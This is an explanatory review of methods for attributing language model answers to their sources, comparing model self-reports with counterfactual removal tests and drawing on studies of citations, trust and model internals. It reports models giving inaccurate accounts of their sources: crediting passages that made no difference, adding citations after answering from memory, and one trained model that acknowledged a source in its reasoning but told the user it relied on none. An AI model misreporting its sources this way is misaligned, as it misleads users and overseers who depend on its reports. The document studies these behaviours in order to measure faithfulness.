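# Attributing language model outputs to their sources: asking the model versus recomputing without the source

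## What it means for a source to have shaped an answer

Attribution means identifying which information shaped a language model's answer. This is hard because many answers draw on both the text given to the model, such as search results, tool output or a user's suggestion, and what the model learned in training. The finished answer does not show which of the two it came from. A reader can ask the model for citations or a statement of what it relied on, or can remove a source, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. These methods test different things and can give conflicting results for the same answer.

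A source is any separable piece of information that may have shaped an answer, whether a passage, a tool output, a user's suggestion or a document in the training data.

### Prompts, probabilities and stored knowledge

The text a model receives is its prompt. It contains the user's question and often much that the user never sees, such as instructions from the company running the service. From the prompt the model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product over its tokens:

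P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If a year takes two tokens, with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.94, the probability of the year is their product, about 0.90. Each token's probability depends on the whole prompt, so removing a document can change all of them, and the size of the change measures how much the document contributed.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights (its parameters), without any document in the prompt. This knowledge is uneven across subjects and kinds of fact. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that how well models of the time had memorised facts about a person or thing correlated strongly with its popularity. Fetched documents helped most with obscure subjects and sometimes misled models about well-known ones. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reported the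 same effect of popularity and found models weaker on dates and numbers than on other kinds of fact. Both results predate current models, which may well store more. How well known a subject must be for a model to recall it reliably will differ from model to model.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy for gaps in this knowledge. A search fetches documents that match the question, and the model then writes an answer with those documents in its prompt. RAG doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still draw on its parametric knowledge when it has a passage in its prompt.

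RAG systems commonly attach citations to their answers. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which collected answers from ten search-augmented models, represented each citation as a pair consisting of a sentence in the answer and the web address of the source it relies on. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) points out that in today's services the model itself often decides what to search for and where to place citations. The model then generates the citation in the same way as the sentence it accompanies.

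### Support and dependence

Suppose a user asks when two bridges opened, one obscure and one famous. For each bridge, the prompt contains a passage that gives the opening year, and the model answers correctly and cites the passage. Someone then removes the passages and recomputes the probability of each answer. The numbers below are invented.

| | Obscure bridge | Famous bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct year with the passage | 0.90 | 0.95 |
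| Probability of the correct year without it | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Difference | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Does the passage support the year? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the answer depend on the passage? | Yes | No |

A source supports a claim if its text backs the claim, whether or not the model used it. An answer depends on a source if the model would not have given that answer without the source. Both answers cite passages that support their years, and they look alike on the screen, but only the first depends on its passage. Without the passages, the model would give the right year about 10% of the time for the first answer and 93% of the time for the famous bridge.

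Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, make the same point with the capital of Germany. A model has "Berlin" stored in its parameters, and a retrieved document also names Berlin. The model may take the answer from the document and cite it, or it may produce the answer from its parameters and then find a document that agrees. They call this second case post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. A citation has "correctness" if the cited document supports the statement, and "faithfulness" if the document also had a causal effect on it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which finds training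 sources that influenced it. They note that two research communities had been using the word "attribution" for these separate things.

An answer can also depend on a source that doesn't support it. For example, the passage on the obscure bridge might say only that it opened the year after a great flood, and the model might supply the date of the flood from memory. Without the passage, the model would not give the same answer, but a reader who checks the citation won't find the year there.

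Researchers disagree about how much "used" should mean. Wallat and colleagues define faithfulness so that a citation to the Berlin document can be faithful even if the model could have answered without it, provided the information came from the document. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, look only at behaviour. They call a source influential if the model gives the source's answer when the source is present and rarely gives it otherwise, with "rarely" defined by a count of repeated runs. A passage that only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway is therefore non-influential, whatever happened inside the network. This definition misses some genuine use, but anyone who can rerun the model can apply it. Wallat and colleagues concede that current analytical techniques cannot directly test whether the model's internal process changed.

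### Two ways to find out

The first method is to ask the model which sources it used. Its answer, called a self-report, may be a citation, a closing line such as "relied on: the search result", or a reply to a later question. Asking takes little effort, since the report often comes with the answer, and it works for a reader who has access only to the chat window. However, nothing in the generation process ties the report to what removing a source would show. In the bridge example, the model credits both passages, but its answer depends on only one. Models do credit sources that made no difference to the answer, at rates that vary widely between models.

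A counterfactual method recomputes the output, or its probability, with a source removed or altered, to test whether the model would have said the same thing anyway. The simplest version deletes the passage, keeps the rest of the prompt fixed and compares the new answer with the old one. For the obscure bridge the year will usually change, and for the famous one it will usually stay the same. This takes at least one extra run of the model, and in practice several, because runs can differ by chance. It also requires control over the prompt, which an ordinary user of a search service seldom has. A removal test doesn't check whether the source supports the answer, so the passage with the flood in it would pass easily.

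### When support is enough and when it is not

Often a reader only wants to check a claim. Someone who needs a bridge's opening year for a guidebook can find it on the cited page and stop there, even if the model could have given the year without that page. Worledge and colleagues include question answering and fact checking among the tasks that call for this kind of check. If the collection of sources is current, trustworthy and free of contradictions, one supporting source is enough to accept a claim, whether or not the model ever saw it.

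Dependence matters when the reader wants to treat the answer as evidence in its own right. Zhou and colleagues consider a user who suggests an answer and gets agreement. The agreement is independent corroboration if the model would have given that answer without the suggestion, but it adds no evidence if the model gave the answer only because the user had. For example, a user might ask about one of the bridges, "I think it opened in 1931, is that right?" and the model says yes. For the famous bridge, the reply may be a second opinion. For the obscure one, the model might also have said yes to 1928, in which case its agreement is no evidence about the year. Checking for support does not help here, because a suggestion of 1931 trivially supports an answer of 1931.

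The same reasoning applies to documents. If three retrieved pages and a model all give the same date, but the model took its answer from one of the pages, there are at most three independent sources for the date, and fewer if some of the pages were copied from others. An editor who learns that a page was wrong also needs to know which earlier answers depended on it, because those are the first to redo.

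When a claim is as easy to check as a date, it matters little to the reader whether the model drew it from the cited document. It matters more in the cases Wallat and colleagues have in mind, such as legal and medical questions, where the documents are complex and a simple check of the facts may not be adequate. A reader who cannot work through a long judgment has to rely on the credibility of the court that wrote it, which is reasonable only if the answer came from the judgment. If the model answered from memory and added the citation afterwards, the reader is trusting the court for a claim that its text did not produce.

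Some tasks need both kinds of attribution. In a legal drafting example from Worledge and colleagues, a lawyer wants sources showing that a generated document complies with local law, and also wants to know which existing documents the draft borrows from. Paying authors for contributing to an output requires only identifying whose work contributed.

### What readers take a citation to mean

Readers who see a citation rarely ask which of these properties it has. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports an experiment on this with 303 participants. Each participant typed ten questions of their own into a website, received ChatGPT answers of at most three sentences, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one citation or five. They also randomly assigned those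 who saw citations to receive either valid ones, meaning the top results of a Google search on the answer, or random ones, meaning links left over from other participants' questions.

Mean trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was statistically significant, but the increase from one to five was not. In a regression with demographic controls, having a citation added 0.39 points to trust, but a random citation reduced that by 0.27, leaving trust about 0.13 points higher than with no citations. According to the abstract, trust increased even when citations were random, but this difference is small relative to the standard errors of about 0.09 on each coefficient. Those errors are also underestimated, because the regression treated each person's ten ratings as independent. The evidence that citations in general increase trust is stronger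 than the evidence that random ones do.

In the experiment, ChatGPT wrote each answer before the search for citations, which used the answer as its query. None of the citations, valid or random, could therefore have shaped the answer. The valid ones could at best support it, but participants still trusted answers more when they came with citations.

Participants could check a citation by moving the mouse over its number, which displayed the web address. They did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10 per cent, and trust was lower for those answers. The abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, but nobody assigned participants to check or not to check, so the result is a correlation, and doubt may well have led them to check. Consistent with this, participants who checked a random citation did not go on to rate later answers lower.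 When participants checked random citations, mean trust was 7.55, which Ding and colleagues could not distinguish from the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

A larger study found a smaller effect in the same direction. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews, with and without the original references. The references raised trust by 0.09 on a seven-point scale. Replacing one reference with a broken or irrelevant link did not significantly change trust, though this is a milder test than a wholly random citation because only one link per answer changed. *Search Arena* (2025), which analysed users' preferences between answers from search-augmented models, found that irrelevant citations were associated with a preference for the answer almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29).

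Experts seem less easily swayed by citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two cited answers to a scientific question. An answer with more citations than the other was somewhat less likely to win (by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference), and one that drew on a wider spread of sources was slightly more likely to win. In a second, much smaller set, annotators with doctoral-level training also marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. These judges never compared a cited answer with an uncited one, so their choices do not contradict the trust experiments. Because they had access to the cited sources, they could judge whether a source supported an answer, but not whether the answer depended on it, since the passage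 on the famous bridge reads the same whether or not the model needed it.

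## Asking the model: kinds of self-report and how the model produces them

The meaning of a self-report depends on when someone asks for it and how they word the request. Researchers have studied self-reports in citations, closing lines, replies to later questions, and remarks about sources in a model's reasoning text.

### Citations inside the answer

To get inline citations, the operator of a search service numbers the retrieved passages in the prompt and instructs the model to put a passage's number after the statement that passage supports. The reader sees these numbers, usually as links. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, distinguish this method from two others. In one, the model selects passages first and then writes only from those. In the other, the system searches for citations after the answer is written. A citation that a separate tool adds afterwards,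 as in the trust experiment by Ding and colleagues, is not a self-report.

In their own prompts, Buchmann and Gurevych ask for "the paragraph that can be used to verify the answer", or for all the necessary paragraphs when the answer needs several. They are requesting support for the answer, and want the model to cite a relevant document even if it had already learned the contents.

An inline citation can only point to something the operator has numbered, which usually excludes the user's own suggestion, the operator's instructions and the model's parametric knowledge. A sentence without a citation may come from parametric knowledge, or from a source the model failed to cite.

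The citations can also be incomplete. Buchmann and Gurevych call this citation failure and distinguish it from response failure, in which the answer is wrong. Their example is a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the DR Congo. One retrieved document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", no combination of the documents supports the answer, so better citations would not help. If it gives the right date but cites an irrelevant document instead of the one about the capital, only the citations have failed.

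To measure citation failure alone, they scored 18 models only on questions that each model had answered correctly. Every question came with about 20 documents, and the researchers knew which ones were necessary. When one document held the answer, every model with at least three billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. When the answer required a chain of facts from two to four documents, Llama-3.1-8B cited 54% of the necessary documents, and GPT-5.2, the best of the 18, cited 87%. Most models cited too few documents on these questions. They were most likely to cite the document with the final answer and often left out documents from earlier in the chain.

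In the Congo example, that would mean citing the report of the coup but not the passage on Kinshasa. A removal test might well give the same result, since most models can name the capital without the passage. But memory doesn't seem to explain missing citations in general. On the set of chained questions where the researchers checked this, models cited more completely when they could have answered without any documents.

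### A closing line

Zhou and colleagues end every prompt with an instruction to add a line beginning "RELIED ON:", which the reader sees along with the answer. In this line, the model has to name any information from the user or from documents that its answer "depends on", or write "none" if it answered from its own knowledge alone. Unlike a numbered citation, the line can name a user's suggestion, a search result or another AI system's answer. However, it covers the answer as a whole, so the reader of a long answer can't use it to trace each sentence to its source.

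Some lines are too terse to count as reports. When the prompt contained a tag with a supposedly verified answer, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, often copied the tag into the line but did not report relying on it.

Mentioning the user's suggestion elsewhere in an answer does not replace naming it in the closing line. Zhou and colleagues examined answers, most of them from commercial models, that agreed with the user's suggestion but named nothing in the closing line. About 13% mentioned or assessed the suggestion somewhere in the text, in phrases such as "Norway (which you mentioned)", but did not tell the user whether the answer depended on it.

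### A question after the answer

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let the model finish its answer, then ask whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. The model replies with one word, "context" or "knowledge". Users can ask this kind of question themselves. Because the question comes after the answer, it cannot change what the model wrote, whereas an instruction to cite is part of the prompt and may affect the answer.

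A one-word reply gives little detail about an answer's source. If the prompt contains ten documents, "context" does not identify which of them the model used. No single word fits an answer that combines a passage about a flood with a date from memory, and it is unclear which word would apply to an answer based on a user's suggestion.

### A remark in the reasoning text

Many models write out reasoning before the answer, and this text sometimes includes a remark about a source, for example that the user has proposed an answer and the model is inclined to accept it. These remarks often appear unprompted. A developer who monitors the model can read them, but the user often cannot. Zhou and colleagues tested eleven commercial models, and the providers did not show them the reasoning either.

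A model can acknowledge a source in its reasoning but omit it from its answer. In one case, Zhou and colleagues asked a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to report its sources which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated. A tag in the prompt gave the answer as Fidel Castro. Without the tag, the model had correctly answered "Leon Trotsky" in all four runs. With it, the model named the tag as the source at the end of its reasoning, but its answer to the user was "Fidel Castro" and "RELIED ON: none".

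They found the same gap on a larger scale in a copy of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged 77% of the 52 influential suggestions in the test, but in its closing lines it acknowledged none. In its reasoning it also credited 32% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so a user who could read that text still couldn't be sure which suggestions had mattered. These figures come from one small, specially trained model, and the rates in other models may be quite different.

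### How the wording changes the question

Small changes in an instruction can change which reply is correct. The table applies three wordings to the bridges from the previous section. The last column covers the case where the model has to supply the date of the flood from memory.

| The model has to name | Obscure bridge, passage gives the year | Famous bridge, passage gives the year | Obscure bridge, passage gives only the flood |
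|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that verify the answer | Cite it | Cite it | Not sufficient on its own |
| Information it got from the passage | Cite it | Unclear from the output | Cite it for the flood, not for the year |
| Information without which the answer would be different | Credit it | "None" | Credit it |

The top row is about support, the middle row is about where the information came from, and the bottom row is about dependence. The middle question resembles the instruction van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave their model in *How Do LLMs Cite?*. They told it to use and cite the document if it was relevant, to answer from its own knowledge without a citation if it was not, and never to cite information it did not get from the document. A model that follows these rules cites a document exactly when the document is relevant. For the famous bridge, the rules require a citation even though the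 model could have answered without the passage.

The standard "RELIED ON" instruction is ambiguous when, for example, a model already knows the year the famous bridge opened and also reads it in a passage. The model has not obviously answered "from its own knowledge alone", but its answer does not depend on the passage either. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried a stricter version, in which the model has to name only information whose removal would change its final answer. Otherwise it has to write "none", even if the information agrees with the answer or came up in its reasoning. The model cannot run this removal test, so it has to predict the result. In their tests, the stricter wording changed how often open models credited a suggestion more than how accurately they did so.

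Anyone comparing a citation with a removal test should first check what the instruction asked for. If it asked for a passage that verifies the answer, the model can correctly cite the passage on the famous bridge even if it would have given the same answer without it. A removal test would count that citation as a false attribution.

### Where a later report comes from

When a model replies "context" or "knowledge", it could arrive at the word in at least three ways, which Afendulev and colleagues set out as hypotheses:

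- **Re-reading the document.** The model looks at the document again and checks whether the answer is there.
- **Judging the answer.** The model compares the answer with what it knows and replies "knowledge" if the two agree.
- **Reading a stored trace.** The model draws on something that its earlier processing of the question and answer left behind.

To tell these apart, the researchers edited the model's key-value cache after the answer and before the question about its source. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a later token, it computes a third list, the query, and compares it with the keys of the tokens so far. A close match gives a token a large weight, and the model then adds up the values according to these weights:

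output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …, where each weight aₜ is proportional to exp(q · kₜ / √d)

Here q is the query, kₜ and vₜ are the key and value of token t, d is the length of the key, and the weights add up to one. The software stores the keys and values in a cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. When the model writes its next token, it can access the earlier text only through this cache.

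A token's key and value depend on the text before it as well as on the token itself. The word "France" in a question gets different values after a sentence about France than after a sentence about snow. The researchers could therefore keep every word of a conversation the same and change only the keys and values stored for those words.

They used 155 simple facts, such as capitals, authors and chemical symbols. For each fact, they wrote four types of one-sentence documents, all of equal length. They told the model to use a document if it was relevant, even if it contradicted what the model knew, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge.

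| Document before "What is the capital of France?" | Answer | Report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

The first experiment tested whether a model re-reads the document when it reports the source of its answer. After a model had read that the capital was Tokyo and answered "Tokyo", the researchers either dropped the document's entries from the cache or replaced them with those of an irrelevant document. They kept the entries for the question and answer. If the model re-read the document, its report should have changed from "context" to "knowledge". This happened in 0% of cases on all four models. In the reverse test, a model had answered "Paris" from memory, and swapping in a sentence that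 named Paris as the capital never changed its report from "knowledge" to "context". The models could quote the new document on request, so they had access to it.

The document could already have influenced the answer before these edits, so they do not test the effect of removing the document. An unchanged report therefore does not mean that the document made no difference.

For the second experiment, the researchers paired two runs with the same question and answer but different documents. They copied the keys and values of the question and answer from one run, the donor, into the other, the recipient, and left the recipient's document in place. Every report followed the donor, in all four pairings and on all four models. For example, a recipient whose document still contained the sentence about Paris reported "knowledge" if the donor's document was about snow. Copying from a donor with the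 same type of document changed nothing. This counts against the idea that the model simply judges the answer, because neither the answer nor the model's knowledge had changed. With longer passages from Wikipedia, 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the donor.

On three of the four models, the entries for the question alone changed 75% to 100% of the reports, while the entries for the answer alone changed at most 3%. The pattern was less regular on OLMo-3.1-32B. Much of the trace thus seems to exist before the model starts its answer.

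Afendulev and colleagues then tried to produce the effect without a donor, on the two smaller models. They took the average difference between the values in runs with a supporting document and those in runs with an irrelevant one. They added this difference to the values for the question and answer, or subtracted it, after multiplying it by a strength α:

new value = old value ± α × average difference

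They computed the difference on some kinds of fact and tested steering with it on others. At α = 3, steering reversed between 98.9% and 100% of reports, depending on the model and the type of document, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. At α = 1, the size of the difference that occurs naturally, steering reversed between 0% and 43% of reports.

A related test avoids this exaggeration. The researchers copied, at its natural size, only the part of the donor's keys and values that lies along the directions they had found. This changed 97.9% of reports on one model and 100% on the other. Copying everything except that part changed 1.1% and 0%.

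Applying the steering while the model was still answering also changed the answer itself in many runs. When the model was given a document naming Tokyo and told to trust it, steering towards memory switched the answer to "Paris" in 71% of cases on OLMo-3-7B and 51% on Qwen3-8B. When the model was told to prefer memory, steering towards the document switched the answer in 85% and 73% of cases, respectively. Random changes switched few answers except in one condition, where they switched 24%. The signal behind the report therefore has some connection with the model's choice of source.

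These results all come from a narrow setting. The four models have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the conversations were under 300 tokens long, and the researchers switched off the Qwen models' reasoning and used a single wording for the source question. They kept only runs in which the model had given the expected answer and the expected report before any edit. That was 92% to 100% of runs in nearly all conditions, but the 100% figures still only show what changes a report that was already as expected, and don't measure how accurate reports are.

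The results also do not show that the trace records whether the model used the source. In the main comparison, the document was relevant whenever the model reported "context", and the model was instructed to use it, so any available source was also one the model was supposed to use. Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate availability from use by keeping a false document in place and changing only whether the instruction favoured the document or memory. Steering along the resulting difference also changed the model's reports, but unevenly, and the content of the answers could have contributed because it differed between the two instructions. They conclude that the trace may represent whether evidence was available, whether the model used it, or both.

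The true sentence about Paris is an example of this problem. The researchers had checked that each model could recall the facts from memory, and the models still answered "Paris" when the prompt contained a sentence about snow instead, so the sentence about Paris was non-influential by the removal criterion. The models still reported "context", and the screening kept only the runs in which they did. Zhou and colleagues would score this report as a false attribution, but it could still be faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition.

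The dependence on stored state may matter in long conversations. If a service drops old search results to save space and then reprocesses the remaining text, the model computes new keys and values for the question and answer without those results. It might then switch to reporting "knowledge" for an answer that came from a search result. Afendulev and colleagues did not test this because they deliberately kept the old keys and values.

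### What triggers a citation marker

A model writes citation markers as it answers, so they may have a different cause from a report it gives afterward. Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to look for the cause of these markers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each prompt twice, once with a document that answered the question ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated sentence of the same structure and length. They copied an activation, an internal result of the computation, from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's tendency to cite.

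To measure that tendency, they compared two possible tokens after the answer. An opening bracket would start a citation and a full stop would end the sentence. The model gives each token a raw score, the logit, which it later converts into a probability, and the difference between the two logits shows which token it favours. The effect of a patch is the share of the gap between the two runs that it closes:

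effect = (patched difference − difference with unrelated document) / (difference with relevant document − difference with unrelated document)

Suppose the difference is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the unrelated one. A patch that raises the difference from −4 to 0 has an effect of 4/8, or 0.5.

The patches suggested that the process is spread over many parts of the network. In the first layer, the model adds information to its representation of "Uganda" in the document. It then passes this information to the word "Uganda" in the question, which in effect marks the word as one that the document also mentions. Patching the activation at the second "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's text was identical in both runs. Components in the middle layers add to the signal, and later components raise the bracket's score above the full stop's.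 Disrupting one middle component could remove more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but no single component could restore more than a modest part of it.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between the question and the document. If citations depended on where the answer came from, we would expect the activation at the answer itself to be among the most decisive, but it was not. They acknowledge that they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they do not know how much that process overlaps with citation. The experiment also does not show whether a matching name is enough by itself, because the unrelated sentences lacked both the name in the question and the answer. A document about Uganda that did not mention its capital would test this.

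To check that they had found the right components, the researchers strengthened or weakened them and observed how the citations changed. Multiplying the output of components that promote citation by 1.2 fixed more than 90% of missed citations, with almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers. Multiplying the output of components necessary for citation by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 spurious citations and slightly reduced accuracy, but 13 cases are too few to estimate the removal rate reliably.

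Across all the questions, strengthening the components produced more correct citations when the document was relevant and slightly more spurious ones when it was not. Weakening them reduced both. The components therefore seem to control how likely the model is to cite, and adjusting them does little to help it distinguish correct citations from spurious ones.

Van Dort and Heuss also tested the same components on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. They counted a citation as correct only if the model cited all the necessary documents and no others. Strengthening the components raised the share of questions with correct citations from 0.1% to 2.4% of 6,808, so the model still failed on almost all of them. At a slightly higher strength, the number of questions with both a correct answer and correct citations rose from 4 to 124.

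Part of the failure was in formatting, since the model sometimes wrote "from Document 1" instead of a number in brackets. The prompt probably contributed too, because van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B no worked examples. When Buchmann and Gurevych gave it three, it cited 54% of the necessary documents in their chained questions. The two studies also used different questions and scoring, so their figures are only loosely comparable. Still, the HotpotQA result is weak evidence about how models choose among several documents.

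### Whether the two findings conflict

The two studies explain different events, so their findings need not conflict. Afendulev and colleagues examine a one-word reply given after the answer is complete, and find that this report depends on state that the model produced while answering. Van Dort and Heuss examine the choice between a bracket and a full stop while the model is still writing, and find that a citation depends largely on matching names, which sounds less reassuring. The studies also used different models, and neither team studied both events in the same model.

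The findings may also have more in common than the conclusions suggest. Both teams compared runs with relevant and irrelevant documents, and both found an important part of the signal in the tokens of the question, before the answer begins. If the model marks the word "Uganda" in the question as a country the document also mentions, that mark could lead to a citation, and it could also be part of what later leads to the reply "context". This is a conjecture, but it would explain much of both sets of results without assuming that the model records where it got its answer.

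Researchers still disagree about whether the signal is related to the choice of source. Afendulev and colleagues found that the same steering that changed the model's reports also switched its answers between the document and memory. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citation runs in parallel with answering. When they adjusted the citation components, the answers stayed mostly correct. But their documents gave the true answer, as a correct memory would, so the answers could not have revealed a change of source. Repeating the adjustment with documents that contradict the model's memory, like the sentence about Tokyo, would show whether the source of the answer changes along with the citation.

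## Removing sources and recomputing the answer

A removal test runs the model on a changed prompt and compares the result with the original. It has five steps:

1. Divide the prompt into sources, such as sentences, passages or documents.
2. Decide what to compare: the answers themselves, or the probability of the original answer.
3. Remove one or more sources and keep the rest of the prompt fixed.
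4. Turn the change into a score for each source.
5. Set a threshold at which a source counts as influential.

Researchers make these choices differently, and the same passage can come out as influential under one set of choices and non-influential under another.

### Dividing the prompt and the answer

Small units show more precisely where an answer came from, but there are more of them to test, and they depend on one another. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses sentences. In one question set, where each prompt contained a whole Wikipedia article, this gave an average of 166 sources per prompt and a maximum of 872. Deleting a sentence can change what its neighbours mean. If a text introduces John, then Charlie, and then says that "he" often travels, removing the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. *ContextCite*'s scores predicted the effects of removal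 less well for single words than for sentences, perhaps because an answer can depend on many words at once.

One can start with large units and then divide only the ones that matter. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, found on HotpotQA that a paragraph's score correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with the sum of its sentences' scores. A paragraph that scores near zero is therefore unlikely to contain a sentence that matters.

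A user's suggestion is easy to delete because the question still makes sense without it. But Zhou and colleagues point out that removing a system prompt, the conversation history or a tool output in the middle of a longer task may change the task itself. An operator can replace the source with a placeholder, which preserves the numbering of the other passages but adds new text to the prompt.

A long answer also needs to be divided, because its sentences may come from different sources. ContextCite can score sources for a single statement by computing the statement's probability given the prompt and the part of the answer before it. But if the answer has already said that a man was born in 1990, the model can give his age in the next sentence without the passage that states his birth year, so that passage will score low for that sentence.

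### Regenerating the answer

The most direct comparison is to let the model answer again without the source. Because runs can differ by chance, Zhou and colleagues generate four new answers. Their rule applies to a source that points to a known answer, such as a user's suggestion of 1931. Let c be the number of the four new answers that match the source's answer. The source is

- influential if the original answer matches the source's answer and c is 0 or 1;
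- non-influential if the original answer does not match it, or if c is 3 or 4;
- unscored if the original answer matches it and c is 2.

The rule checks for one particular answer and ignores other changes. If a user's wrong suggestion leads the model to write a correction, the suggestion has affected the text but counts as non-influential because the model did not adopt it.

Four reruns were usually enough to label whether a suggestion had influenced the answer to the short factual questions in this study. Between 1% and 6% of user suggestions were unscored, depending on the model and question set. When the researchers simulated new sets of four reruns from the observed counts, 97% to 98% of the labels stayed the same. For some questions, they also generated eight answers with the suggestion and eight without it. Where they had found influence, the suggestion raised the share of answers adopting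 it by 82 percentage points in the untrained model. Where they had found no influence, the average rise was 7 to 9 points. Most suggestions in these tests either decided the answer or hardly affected it, which made them easy to label.

Deciding whether two answers match is itself difficult. A simple text search for "Bach" would count "Vivaldi wrote it, not Bach" as a match. Zhou and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to compare answers, and two human annotators agreed with it on 89% and 99% of 100 answers. Some of its mistakes changed whether a user's suggestion was labelled influential. Asked what keeps falling on the singer's head in a Burt Bacharach song, the model being tested answered "raindrops" with the user's suggestion and mostly "rain" without it. Gemini classified these as different answers, so the suggestion was labelled influential even though the model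 gave nearly the same answer without it.

### Scoring the original answer

The alternative keeps the original answer and measures how much less likely it becomes. Nothing has to be compared by meaning, because the text stays the same. The software places the original answer after the shortened prompt, and the model computes the probability of each of its tokens. Removing one source at a time in this way gives the leave-one-out score, which Liu and colleagues define for an answer y, a prompt x and a source s as

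score(s) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x without s)

With natural logarithms, the passage on the obscure bridge scores log 0.90 − log 0.10 = 2.20, and the passage on the famous bridge scores log 0.95 − log 0.93 = 0.02. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the passage made the year 9 times as likely for the obscure bridge and 1.02 times as likely for the famous one.

The table adds a third bridge, for which the model gives the right year only some of the time without the passage. The last three rows of the table show the chance of each label under Zhou and colleagues' rule, assuming that the original answer gave the year stated in the passage and that the reruns are independent.

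| | Obscure bridge | Famous bridge | Half-remembered bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the year with the passage | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability without it | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Leave-one-out score | 2.20 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Chance of "influential" | 94.8% | 0.1% | 24.1% |
| Chance of "unscored" | 4.9% | 2.5% | 36.8% |
| Chance of "non-influential" | 0.4% | 97.3% | 39.1% |

The methods agree on the first two bridges. For the third, the label is nearly random, while the leave-one-out score is the same every time and falls between the scores for the other two.

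The score also has weaknesses. It reflects wording as well as content. If the answer repeats the word "inaugurated" from the passage, removing the passage will make that word less likely even if the model would still have given the right year. The score also adds up over tokens. If removing a passage makes each of 100 tokens just 2% less likely, the total is 2.02, almost as high as for the obscure bridge. Someone who wants to know where the year came from should score only the tokens of the year. Scoring requires a system that returns probabilities for a given text. If a service returns only finished answers, regeneration is the only option.

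### When the two comparisons disagree

Suppose the software always picks the most likely token, a setting known as greedy decoding. The model would then give the same year for the half-remembered bridge with and without the passage. Removing the passage lowers that year's probability by 0.40, but the remaining 0.55 is still more than any other year can have. When two answers are nearly tied, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 may be enough to change the answer, even though the leave-one-out score is only 0.04.

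Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, work out how far a changed answer can stand in for a change in probabilities. The quantity they would like to measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible token w, with the source (p) and without it (p′):

KL = Σ p(w) × log( p(w) / p′(w) )

The measure is zero if removing the source changes nothing, and it grows as the probabilities with and without the source move apart. Their software did not provide token probabilities, so they used a substitute based on regenerated text. The substitute weights the change in the answer's words at 0.8 and the change in its citations at 0.2.

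They then prove a one-sided result for greedy decoding. Suppose that, up to the point where the two answers diverge, the model gives its preferred token a probability of at least 1 − ε, with ε below one half. If the answer changes, then at the first token that differs

KL ≥ 2 × (½ − ε)²

Without the source, another token becomes the most likely, so the original token's probability is at most ½. Its probability has therefore fallen by at least ½ − ε, and a standard inequality gives the minimum divergence for a drop of that size. With ε = 0.05, the minimum is 0.405.

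An unchanged answer gives no such guarantee. If we treat the year as one token and all other years as a single alternative, the divergence for the half-remembered bridge is 0.409, slightly more than the minimum for a changed answer at the same level of confidence, even though the answer stays the same. So under these conditions a changed answer is good evidence that the source affected the probabilities, but an unchanged answer doesn't rule out an effect. The minimum divergence for a changed answer also shrinks to zero as ε approaches one half, as in the near tie.

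Regenerating the answer without a source directly tests whether the answer depends on that source. Comparing the probability of the original answer with and without each source is more useful for ranking dozens of sources, because removing most of them one at a time will not change the answer.

### Setting a threshold

Using leave-one-out scores to decide which sources are relevant requires a threshold. In one analysis, Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a source relevant if removing it changes the probability of the statement by a factor of at least two, which corresponds to a score of 0.69. By that standard, the passage about the obscure bridge is relevant, but the passage about the half-remembered bridge, with a factor of 1.73, falls just short.

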